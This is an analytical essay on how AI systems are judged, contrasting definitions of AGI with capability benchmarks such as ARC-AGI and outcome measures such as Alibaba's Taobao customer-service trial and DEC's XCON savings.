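# Defining intelligence or measuring results: how AI products are judged

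## Capability, outcome and the meaning of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do the wide range of things people can do with their minds. There is no agreed test for it, but several leading AI companies, together worth more than $1 trillion, say they are racing towards it, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Some developers avoid the term and instead report results such as hours saved, revenue, economic growth and extra years of healthy life.

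A definition of intelligence sets out what counts as intelligent, while a figure for hours saved measures a result of using a product. There is also a good deal of evidence of a third kind, about what a system can do. An ordinary office product shows how the three are related.

### From model to outcome

In 2023 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, built an AI that drafts replies for the human agents who answer complaints on Taobao, its main shopping platform. The company ran a trial of it early in 2024, and *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial can be read as a chain that runs from a model to a product, then to the agents' use of that product, and finally to an outcome.

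The model is the trained program that produces text. Alibaba combined its Qwen large language models with algorithms it had tuned for customer support, drawing on service chats and order details. One can measure the model's capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. An engineer might take a thousand old chats, cut each one off after the customer's opening messages, and count how often the model identifies the actual problem. A fixed set of tasks like this, with a scoring rule, is a benchmark. The stated conditions need to include cost. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* puts the cost of one visual puzzle for OpenAI's o3 model, shortly before its release, at about $30 in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Such prices would be too high for drafting a reply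 about a late parcel.

People use a model through a product. Taobao's customer service agents saw an extra message box, hidden from customers, with a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. An agent could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. Measures of this product include how quickly a draft appears, what it costs and how often an agent would have to correct it. The same model in a chatbot that answered customers directly would be a different product, because no agent could correct a wrong draft before the customer saw it.

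Agents who had the assistant used a suggestion in about 21.5% of chats. About 17.9% of them never used it, and 6.2% used it in every chat. Newer and lower-rated agents used it more, and agents used it less when they were handling several conversations at once.

An outcome measure records what changed in the world because people used a system. This requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, the counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly. Alibaba approximated it with a randomized trial of 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks, 2,895 had access to the assistant and 3,045 worked without it. Access cut the time agents took to identify a customer's issue by 7.9%, or about three seconds on the average chat, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point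 scale. The share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days did not change.

Those figures describe the effect of *having* the assistant, and they average in all the agents who ignored it. To estimate the effect of *using* it, Ni and colleagues in essence divided the effect of access by the extra use that access produced:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use

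The estimated effect on ratings is 0.184 points for using the tool, compared with 0.042 for having access to it, which implies that access raised use by about 23 percentage points. The estimated time savings from use are also larger, at 27.6% for identifying the issue and 4.1% for the whole chat. A sales brochure could truthfully print 1.1% or 4.1%, so readers would need to know whether the figure measures the effect of access or of use.

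The averages also hide differences between agents. Those with low ratings before the trial gained most. Among the best-rated fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back, although these agents had the same model in the same message box. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted their routine, since the top agents who used it spent longer away in other chats before returning to the customer. An outcome therefore depends on the system, the people who use it and how they work, so one cannot infer the system's capability from it.

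### Defining intelligence, measuring capability, measuring outcomes

Arguments about AGI tend to treat three activities as one: defining intelligence, measuring what systems can do, and measuring what happens when people use them. These can be done separately. The Taobao trial, for example, did not require anyone to define intelligence. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he doesn't think it matters whether today's models are "artificially generally intelligent", since they are useful either way. A developer who agrees with him may still want to test which tasks a model gets right before putting it to work.

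Defining intelligence is the hardest of the three to finish. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some emphasize learning, others adapting to one's surroundings or abstract thought, and one psychologist offered "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter found that the definitions repeatedly describe intelligence as a property of an agent dealing with an environment, connect it with success at some goal, and make it depend on adapting when goals and environments change. Their own definition is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", though they conceded that it is difficult to call any one definition objectively correct.

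In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test that needs no definition of thinking. He argued that if the ordinary use of the words settled their meaning, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he found absurd. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The game therefore tests a machine's capability by comparing it with a human's.

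In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live competition based on a later version of the game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. According to Kahn, it did so using few of the cognitive skills that people have. Anyone who replaces a question with a test therefore still has to show that the test is relevant to the question.

### Construct validity and proxies

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. When a person passes the bar exam, for example, an employer can reasonably assume abilities the exam never checked, such as following a client's story or noticing that a document is missing. A machine's training data may have included much of the exam material, so the same inference can fail even if the machine's score is accurate. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific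 American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine with a given score will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score can.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to check a model's performance by rephrasing the questions or asking similar ones. It also usually treats success on a particular dataset as necessary for mastery of a task, but never as sufficient. An easier alternative is to define intelligence by the test, as the psychologist E. G. Boring did in 1923 when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, but then no result can show that the test is a bad one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) cites Boring's line in setting out the charge that intelligence testing is circular.

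Outcome figures have a related weakness when they rely on proxies, which are quantities that people measure because they cannot measure the thing of interest directly. Alibaba wants to know whether its agents solved the customer's problem, but no log file records that, so it counts repeat contacts within three days. This is a sensible proxy, but it treats a customer who gives up the same as one who got a refund, and it counts a customer who returns on the fifth day as a success. Ni and colleagues therefore have good evidence that repeat contacts did not change, but somewhat weaker evidence about whether the agents solved customers' problems.

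### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a little-noticed 1997 conference paper about future arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine and planning a battle.

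The term caught on only after it was independently coined a second time. In about 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and disliked their working title, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel explains that the existing phrase "strong AI" was unsuitable because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak", which seemed rude to the builders of a chess computer like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. He admits that "general" is a problem too, since no real system is good at everything.

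Much of AI research at the time had turned to single tasks such as chess, and Mitchell told Scientific American that the term "AGI" was a way of getting back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI then, remembers it as a put-down of everybody doing something narrower. In both accounts, the term distinguished broad systems from narrow ones. Peter Voss, another early promoter of the term, also emphasizes breadth when he describes the shared idea as AI capable of learning to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*).

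### Two definitions side by side

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of the principles behind its mission, shifted the emphasis to an economic definition, based on paid work or money: AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn calls this the first time anyone had measured AGI in financial terms, though Gubrud already had mines and factories in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a cognitive definition, based on mental abilities: AGI is a single AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

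Suppose several hundred separate programs do most jobs between them. One keeps accounts, another reads X-rays, another settles Taobao refunds, and each works without supervision and outperforms the people who do that job today. Together they fit the Charter's wording, which refers to "systems" in the plural and counts the work they do. But the accounting program cannot read an X-ray and could not learn to. No single program has the breadth of an educated adult, so on the cognitive definition AGI has not arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that this family of definitions requires parity across the full range of abilities, which means brilliance in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. Hendrycks and colleagues keep economic value out of their definition for much the same reason, pointing out that the iPhone can generate billions without being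 intelligent.

The example depends on how "systems" is read. The word may be an ordinary plural, as in "aeroplanes are machines that fly". Each system would then have to outperform people at most work by itself, and the collection would fail both definitions. The Charter does not specify which reading OpenAI intended. Jobs also change, so a fixed set of programs would stop outperforming people at most work unless somebody kept adding to it. Still, some people in the industry expect something like this collection of specialised programs. Daniel Saks, who runs the AI company Landbase, told Goldman that the future belongs to models with superhuman performance in particular fields, as opposed to a single all-knowing AI.

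A system could also meet a capability definition of AGI without meeting an economic one. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and compare a system with one educated person, not with a whole economy's specialists. A system that satisfies their definition may therefore be unable to lay a brick, or be no better at tax law than a well-read amateur. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also observe that a definition built on economically valuable work assumes that other work matters less. Caring for a parent at home, for example, takes plenty of intelligence, but such a definition gives it little weight because it is unpaid.

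Both kinds of definition are in use, so a claim to have reached AGI depends heavily on who sets the test. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI might start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang answered "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that nobody had said the company must keep its value. Later in the conversation, Kahn reports, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. That September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, just after calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

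## Why some developers set definitions of intelligence aside

OpenAI had been losing enthusiasm for the term "AGI" for some time before Brockman called it a spiritual concept. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." That summer he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", as Goldman reports. Other people in the industry have also stopped using it, some because they find the concept too muddled. Others have customers who would rather hear about costs, worry that the word "intelligence" promises too much, or think the subject keeps people from useful work.

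### A term with too many meanings

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and that the fuzziness used to be harmless. When AI systems could only filter spam or read zip codes, everyone who said "AGI" meant roughly the same thing. People could also imagine AI improving evenly and meeting all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI became very good at some things and stayed poor at others, so it now meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others'. One person may use the term for OpenAI's o3 model with a few tools attached, and another for AI that could run civilization without humans.

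Toner suggests naming a specific milestone, such as AI that does all AI research and development, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. These milestones still describe what systems can do, so she would stop using the word but remain interested in capability. She is wary of using economic figures instead, because some of the people who have thought hardest about the subject believe AI could transform the world without producing startling economic numbers.

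*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025, recruited through social media and mailing lists, and received 303 complete responses. From a list of ten criteria for intelligence, 86% of respondents chose generalization (coping with new types of data and situations), 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning, with no significant differences between research areas. This is more agreement about the criteria than Toner's cloud might suggest. However, 62% did not believe that an adequate test of intelligence exists.

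In a survey by Højer and colleagues, 29% of respondents agreed that the language-model systems of the time were intelligent, fewer than said the same of ants. Asked about their research goals, with several answers allowed, 72.5% chose adding to scientific knowledge, 58.1% creating practically useful technology and 16.2% creating intelligent technology. Many people evidently work on AI without trying to build an intelligence, including academics with no product to sell. Respondents who did want to create intelligent technology were more likely to call existing systems intelligent.

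However, the survey is a poor guide to commercial developers. About 240 respondents worked in academia and 59 in industry, and most worked in North America or north-western Europe. Respondents also volunteered, and Højer and colleagues suspect that the 16.2% may be too high because a survey about intelligence attracts people who care about it. The 29% reflects opinions of systems that are now about two years old. And a researcher who wants to make something useful may have no particular view on whether to judge it by hours saved or by a benchmark.

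### Results a customer can check

Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist at IBM, prefers "artificial useful intelligence" to AGI. "I don't need artificial general intelligence to write an email", he told Nat Rubio-Licht in *AGI might have an efficiency problem*. His argument is largely about efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single board of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses 1,200, and a large model needs tens or hundreds of boards. A company with one narrow task can often use a smaller model built for it. Puri advises businesses to choose the right task, define success, and then improve the system as they learn, all of which they can do without deciding whether it is intelligent.

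Checking a system against a particular need can take very little effort. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, gives an example from a man identified as Simon, who sold AI customer service tools. The IT department of a high-street bank had tried to build a do-everything assistant, which some companies call a "God bot". When Simon and his colleagues typed in "My laptop is broken", the bot replied that it didn't understand and told them to phone IT. Simon had an interest in the bot's failure because he was selling a competing product, but anyone at the bank could have repeated the test. Strictly speaking, the test measured capability, but it required neither a theory of intelligence nor a four-week trial.

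Investors also want results. Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, told Goldman that the move away from AGI was "very healthy", because markets reward execution rather than vague stories about future superintelligence.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, applies a similar standard to whole economies. At the 2025 annual meeting of Madrona, a venture capital firm, he said his "formula" for when AGI has arrived is the developed world growing at 10%. GeekWire (2025) compares this with US growth of 2.8% in 2024. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, compared with about 25 years at 2.8%. Microsoft was investing $80 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, and Nadella said the "social permission" to invest such sums should come from productivity gains across many sectors. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he called companies' announcements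 of their own AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment*.

Nadella in effect still defines AGI, but by an outcome instead of a capability. His growth figure is also looser than it first sounds. On the podcast he mentioned 10%, then 7%, and then 5% after inflation, and he gave no date in either conversation. His favourite comparison raises another problem. He said that spreadsheets sent by email changed business forecasting because the whole way of working changed with them. If the same is true of AI, growth will depend on changes in how offices work as well as on the technology, and Nadella could not tell from a disappointing figure which was at fault.

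### R1/XCON and the money it saved

The practice of judging AI by money saved is at least forty years old. In the late 1970s, customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, could choose from a great many components, and some ordered parts that would not work together or left out an essential one. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and DEC had tried several times to automate the job and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built R1, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists), which DEC renamed XCON. It completed and corrected each order and worked out where the components should go in the cabinets.

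Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, and Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* both put DEC's saving from XCON at $25 million a year. The Middlesex page adds that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that DEC "boasted" of saving more than $40 million a year. The figures need not conflict, because the larger one covers XCON and a related system together. Checking either figure would require knowing what DEC would have spent without the software and whether the company had subtracted the cost of keeping it running.

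Stephen Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 account of his work at DEC, judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers DEC first assigned to maintain XCON were not AI experts, and none of them knew the language McDermott's team had written it in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. XCON had about 750 rules when it reached DEC in 1980 and 2,500 when Polit wrote. By 1987 it had 6,200, and Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that roughly half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language.

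According to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. If each cost the company $150,000 a year, a generous guess for the time, the total would be about $9 million a year. Even if DEC hadn't subtracted that amount from its published savings, XCON would still have been well worth having.

Other companies fared worse than DEC. For several years, Time notes, XCON was the only expert system in commercial use that businesses could look to when judging the technology's value. In effect, they took DEC's results as evidence of what the technology could do elsewhere. But DEC was an unusual customer, with a long history with university AI laboratories and a large volume of orders to spread the costs over. Most companies, Haigh writes, struggled to build the skills they needed in-house, and the market for expert system software collapsed.

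The savings figure also did not measure brittleness. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, explains that expert systems became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered and could not learn as the world changed. They also often handled only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed illness did little for doctors' productivity, because doctors spend little of their time on diagnosis. Even if everything DEC said about XCON was true, a hospital manager who bought an expert system in 1985 on that basis could have wasted the hospital's money.

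### What the word "intelligence" promises

Puri thinks his field did itself "a disservice" by choosing the name artificial intelligence. He says the word "intelligence" makes people wonder what the technology will do to them, and putting "general" in the middle strengthens that reaction. High expectations can also hurt a company when it releases a product. Goldman counts the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 among the biggest reasons that AGI fell out of favour, because many people had expected a breakthrough but saw modest improvements.

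A more modest name may not help much. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that people in the 1980s often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial brand than "artificial intelligence". By the end of the decade the two phrases were equally common in print, and people had inflated expectations of expert systems too. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, had warned his colleagues that such expectations "will eventually result in disaster". He imagined companies failing, funding ending and everybody hurriedly renaming their research projects, and much of this happened within five years.

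People who work with AI do not agree on what to call it either. Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and read them alongside computer analyses of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that one of the main disputes was whether an AI system is a tool or more like a coworker. An interviewee they call Sergio said talk of coworkers was "more a marketing ploy" and that to him AI was still a tool. Mark, whose startup worked on AI that responds to emotion, thought chatbots with no empathy were "garbage".

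Whether people see a product as a tool or a coworker probably affects how they judge it. Someone who buys a tool will want to know what they got done with it, while someone taking on a coworker will also want to know what it can do unsupervised. Anthis and colleagues did not ask about outcome measures, though, so this is an inference from their findings. Of the interviewees they quoted, Pradeep came closest to the subject when he described helping new graduates look beyond the last 1 or 1.5% of performance on a tidy academic dataset and towards effects in the real world.

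The interviews also cannot show how common these views are. The 57 interviews were with 44 people, because 13 took part in both rounds. Anthis found them through LinkedIn attendee lists for AI events, a method that favours people who like networking. He also coded all the transcripts himself.

### Does talk of AGI distract from useful work?

In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AGI within three to five years. A few months later he urged Silicon Valley in the *New York Times* to stop fixating on superhuman AI, arguing that the fixation distracts from building useful technology. Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist at the digital health company Lirio, told Goldman that people who promote AGI "draw resources away from more concrete applications" that could benefit society soonest. Symons did not propose a measure of health to use in place of AGI.

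Puri shares Symons's priorities, but his interview contains a good reply to this. He concedes that the pursuit of general intelligence "drives the progress in technology", and that small, specialized models benefit from what it produces. If he is right, companies can buy cheap, useful narrow models partly because others were pursuing general intelligence.

Asking for useful results too early is also risky. At DEC, Polit's colleagues set up a group to build expert systems for the rest of the company and made it raise its money from other departments. Polit found that this favoured short-term projects with quick results over slower work that might have supported many more applications. Textbooks of the time contain what now looks like a much bigger mistake. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich declined to discuss programs that learn by starting from a random network, because "none of them have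 met with any degree of success". Her judgement was sensible on the evidence she had, but today's leading AI models are descended from those networks.

According to Haigh, researchers kept working on neural networks under other names, such as pattern recognition and machine learning. Hardly anyone used the term AGI before the 2000s, so talk of AGI is not why neural networks survived. This history is a reason to support several lines of research patiently, including some that have not yet produced results, and people can do that whether or not they use the term.

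### Dropping AGI without turning to revenue

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further than Altman, who objected to the term, or Puri, who accepts that the pursuit of general intelligence drives progress. They want researchers to stop using AGI as a guiding goal, but they don't want revenue to take its place. One of the six "traps" they describe is the goal lottery, in which luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that its scientific, engineering or social merits do not justify. One of their examples is the race for top benchmark scores, which bring researchers prestige but are a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. Another is OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work, which they think reduces complicated scientific and social questions to economic ones.

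They recommend instead that researchers pursue many goals at once, state each one specifically, and involve more people in choosing them, including users and the people a system will affect. A goal could be commercial, but it could also be to explain how models generalize or to build a tool for people who could never pay for it. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings".

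Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, and they admit they cannot rule this out. Their main reply is that people are drawn to AGI because it offers one unifying vision, which works against having many goals. They add that "intelligence" and "generality" now carry so many hopes and fears that a careful definition would not keep them in check. This is a persuasive argument against the term, but people disagree about what benefits human beings, the substitute goal, at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. The more specific goals would therefore have to provide nearly all the guidance.

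### Marcus and the charge of retreat

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, says he thinks the definition of AGI is fine and that companies are evading it. In 2023 he defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Goertzel and Legg, who popularized the term, both approved the wording. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed concrete tests, such as watching a film and explaining the characters' motives, or cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

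Marcus calls OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work a "retrenchment" from the cognitive goal, because several hundred specialized programs could do that work without any of them being general. He is harsher about a reported plan by OpenAI and Microsoft to define AGI as $100 billion in profits. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he offers the iPhone as a counterexample, since it is very profitable but is not AGI.

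This is correct as a point about concepts but less secure as history. Marcus contrasts the economic wording with OpenAI's February 2023 description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and says that "mission creep" followed. But the economic wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military work. OpenAI may have strayed from what Goertzel and Legg meant, but it did not switch from a cognitive definition in 2023 to an economic one afterward.

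Marcus also objects to what he calls redefinition "by providing no definition", in which someone writes at length about the consequences of AGI without saying what it is. He gives one of Altman's blog posts as an example. This is a fair complaint about anyone who refuses to define AGI but still makes predictions about it. It doesn't apply to Puri, who doesn't claim that AGI is coming and would be content if his customers never thought about it.

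### How much does commercial interest explain?

The developers who prefer results to definitions also have commercial interests. IBM promotes small and medium-sized models, so Puri's claim that few customers need a general model serves its business. Microsoft sells software to businesses that hope to become more productive. OpenAI's interests have been mixed. Goldman notes that talk of AGI helped the company raise billions, while declaring that AGI had arrived would have had consequences under its contract with Microsoft at the time.

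Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks Altman backed away from the term to avoid regulation. Tegmark compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Other explanations fit Altman's change of tone about as well. He might have been lowering expectations around GPT-5, or he might have come to agree with critics like Toner.

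Self-interest cannot fully explain why some developers prefer other goals to building an intelligence, because many people with little to gain share that preference. Most of the researchers who signed the call to stop treating AGI as a north star work at universities, as do most of those who told Højer and colleagues what they were trying to build. An argument that serves a company's interests can also be correct, since what IBM sells does not determine whether a bank needs a general model to answer questions about broken laptops.

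A more practical way to judge a developer's sincerity is to see whether it accepts a measure that could embarrass it. DEC risked little, because it publicized the savings from a system that had already succeeded. Nadella took some risk by publicly naming a growth rate that no rich country is close to, but he set no deadline, so nobody can say he has missed it. Puri's advice carries more risk for the seller, because a customer who writes down the criteria for success before buying will know if the product fails.

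## How a definition of intelligence becomes a score

Like the customers Puri advises, researchers who want to score a machine's intelligence have to define success first. Then they must choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts and explain what the total means. The best-known attempts are a formula that nobody can calculate exactly, a series of puzzles, nearly all of which the best models have solved, a percentage score, and a scale based on human performance.

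### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their verbal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. The agent can be anything that receives information and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are biased, a player who notices can earn more than one who always guesses one head. The same setup can describe chess or almost any other task.

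The agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The score adds up these values over every environment that a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Environments cannot all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A sensible person asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

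Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a more complex one with K = 5. Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/32.

| | Value in the simple environment | Value in the complex environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 0.9 ≈ 0.153 |

Agent B collects more total reward (1.4 against 1.0), but A gets the higher score because it does better in the more heavily weighted environments. For similar reasons, Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. It excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest, so a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

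Nobody can calculate the real score, because no program can work out K in every case. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. With a few hundred more bits, it could search through all strings of 0s and 1s in order and print the first one whose K is more than a million. But that string would then have a program of under 11,000 bits, so its K could not be more than a million. Researchers can still find upper limits for K by running short programs to see what they produce, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell those from programs that will eventually finish.

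Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated universal intelligence by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, used each program as an environment and averaged the rewards an agent collected. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the average needs no explicit weights. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn (about 90% stayed within the limit) and arranged the rewards so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

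Building a working test meant choosing a programming language, and this choice is the formula's most serious weakness because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a different language, the program describing the second environment in the example above might be short and the one describing the first might be long. If the two values of K changed places, agent B would win by about 0.241 to 0.053, although neither agent had changed.

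Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen in the most extreme way. AIXI is a theoretical agent defined to have the highest possible score. An unfavourable choice of language brings its behaviour close to the minimum score, while a suitable choice can bring any strategy a computer can follow close to the maximum. Their construction puts a heavy weight on an environment that never again rewards an agent once it departs from one chosen strategy. They called the score "entirely subjective", though Hutter had helped to invent it. Legg and Veness had expected that, with a fairly natural language and ordinary learning programs, the choice would matter but would not ruin the test.

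Other researchers have objected to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. The score is now used mainly as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to argue that intelligence is a continuum, and so avoids having to say exactly where AGI begins. That may be reasonable in theory, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a particular product qualifies as AGI.

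### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and priors, which are what it knows at the start, into skill at tasks it has not met before. He objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone. If two students get the same mark in Spanish, one after a month of lessons and the other after five years, the mark doesn't show who learns languages more easily. A fair measure must also account for generalization difficulty, roughly how far the new task lies from anything the system has already seen.

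Chollet's test, ARC, consists of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. The puzzles are new and require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. This is meant to make a system's priors and experience matter less, although ARC does not measure them.

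People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organizers kept only those that at least two people had solved.

Chollet noted in December 2024 that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

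ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Its results changed within months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and the November results published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, put three developers' models close to or at the maximum:

| Model, November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
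|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The last row shows the risk of reading too much into one edition of the test. Inkling 2 Small looks almost as good as GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 but can do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3.

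The scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard one, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in the other, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. In July, OpenAI had found that two general settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from under 8% to 38.3%. Chollet told The Decoder that such differences between companies were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

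ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than its predecessors to measuring efficiency, because it counts actions as well as wins. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the more generous set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency.

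People look much better on cost, however. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per game attempted before bonuses, whereas Astra's test runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also found that some AI systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The action count starts at the first move of a game, so it leaves out what a model learned in training and what a person learned while growing up, although Chollet's definition requires a measure to account for both.

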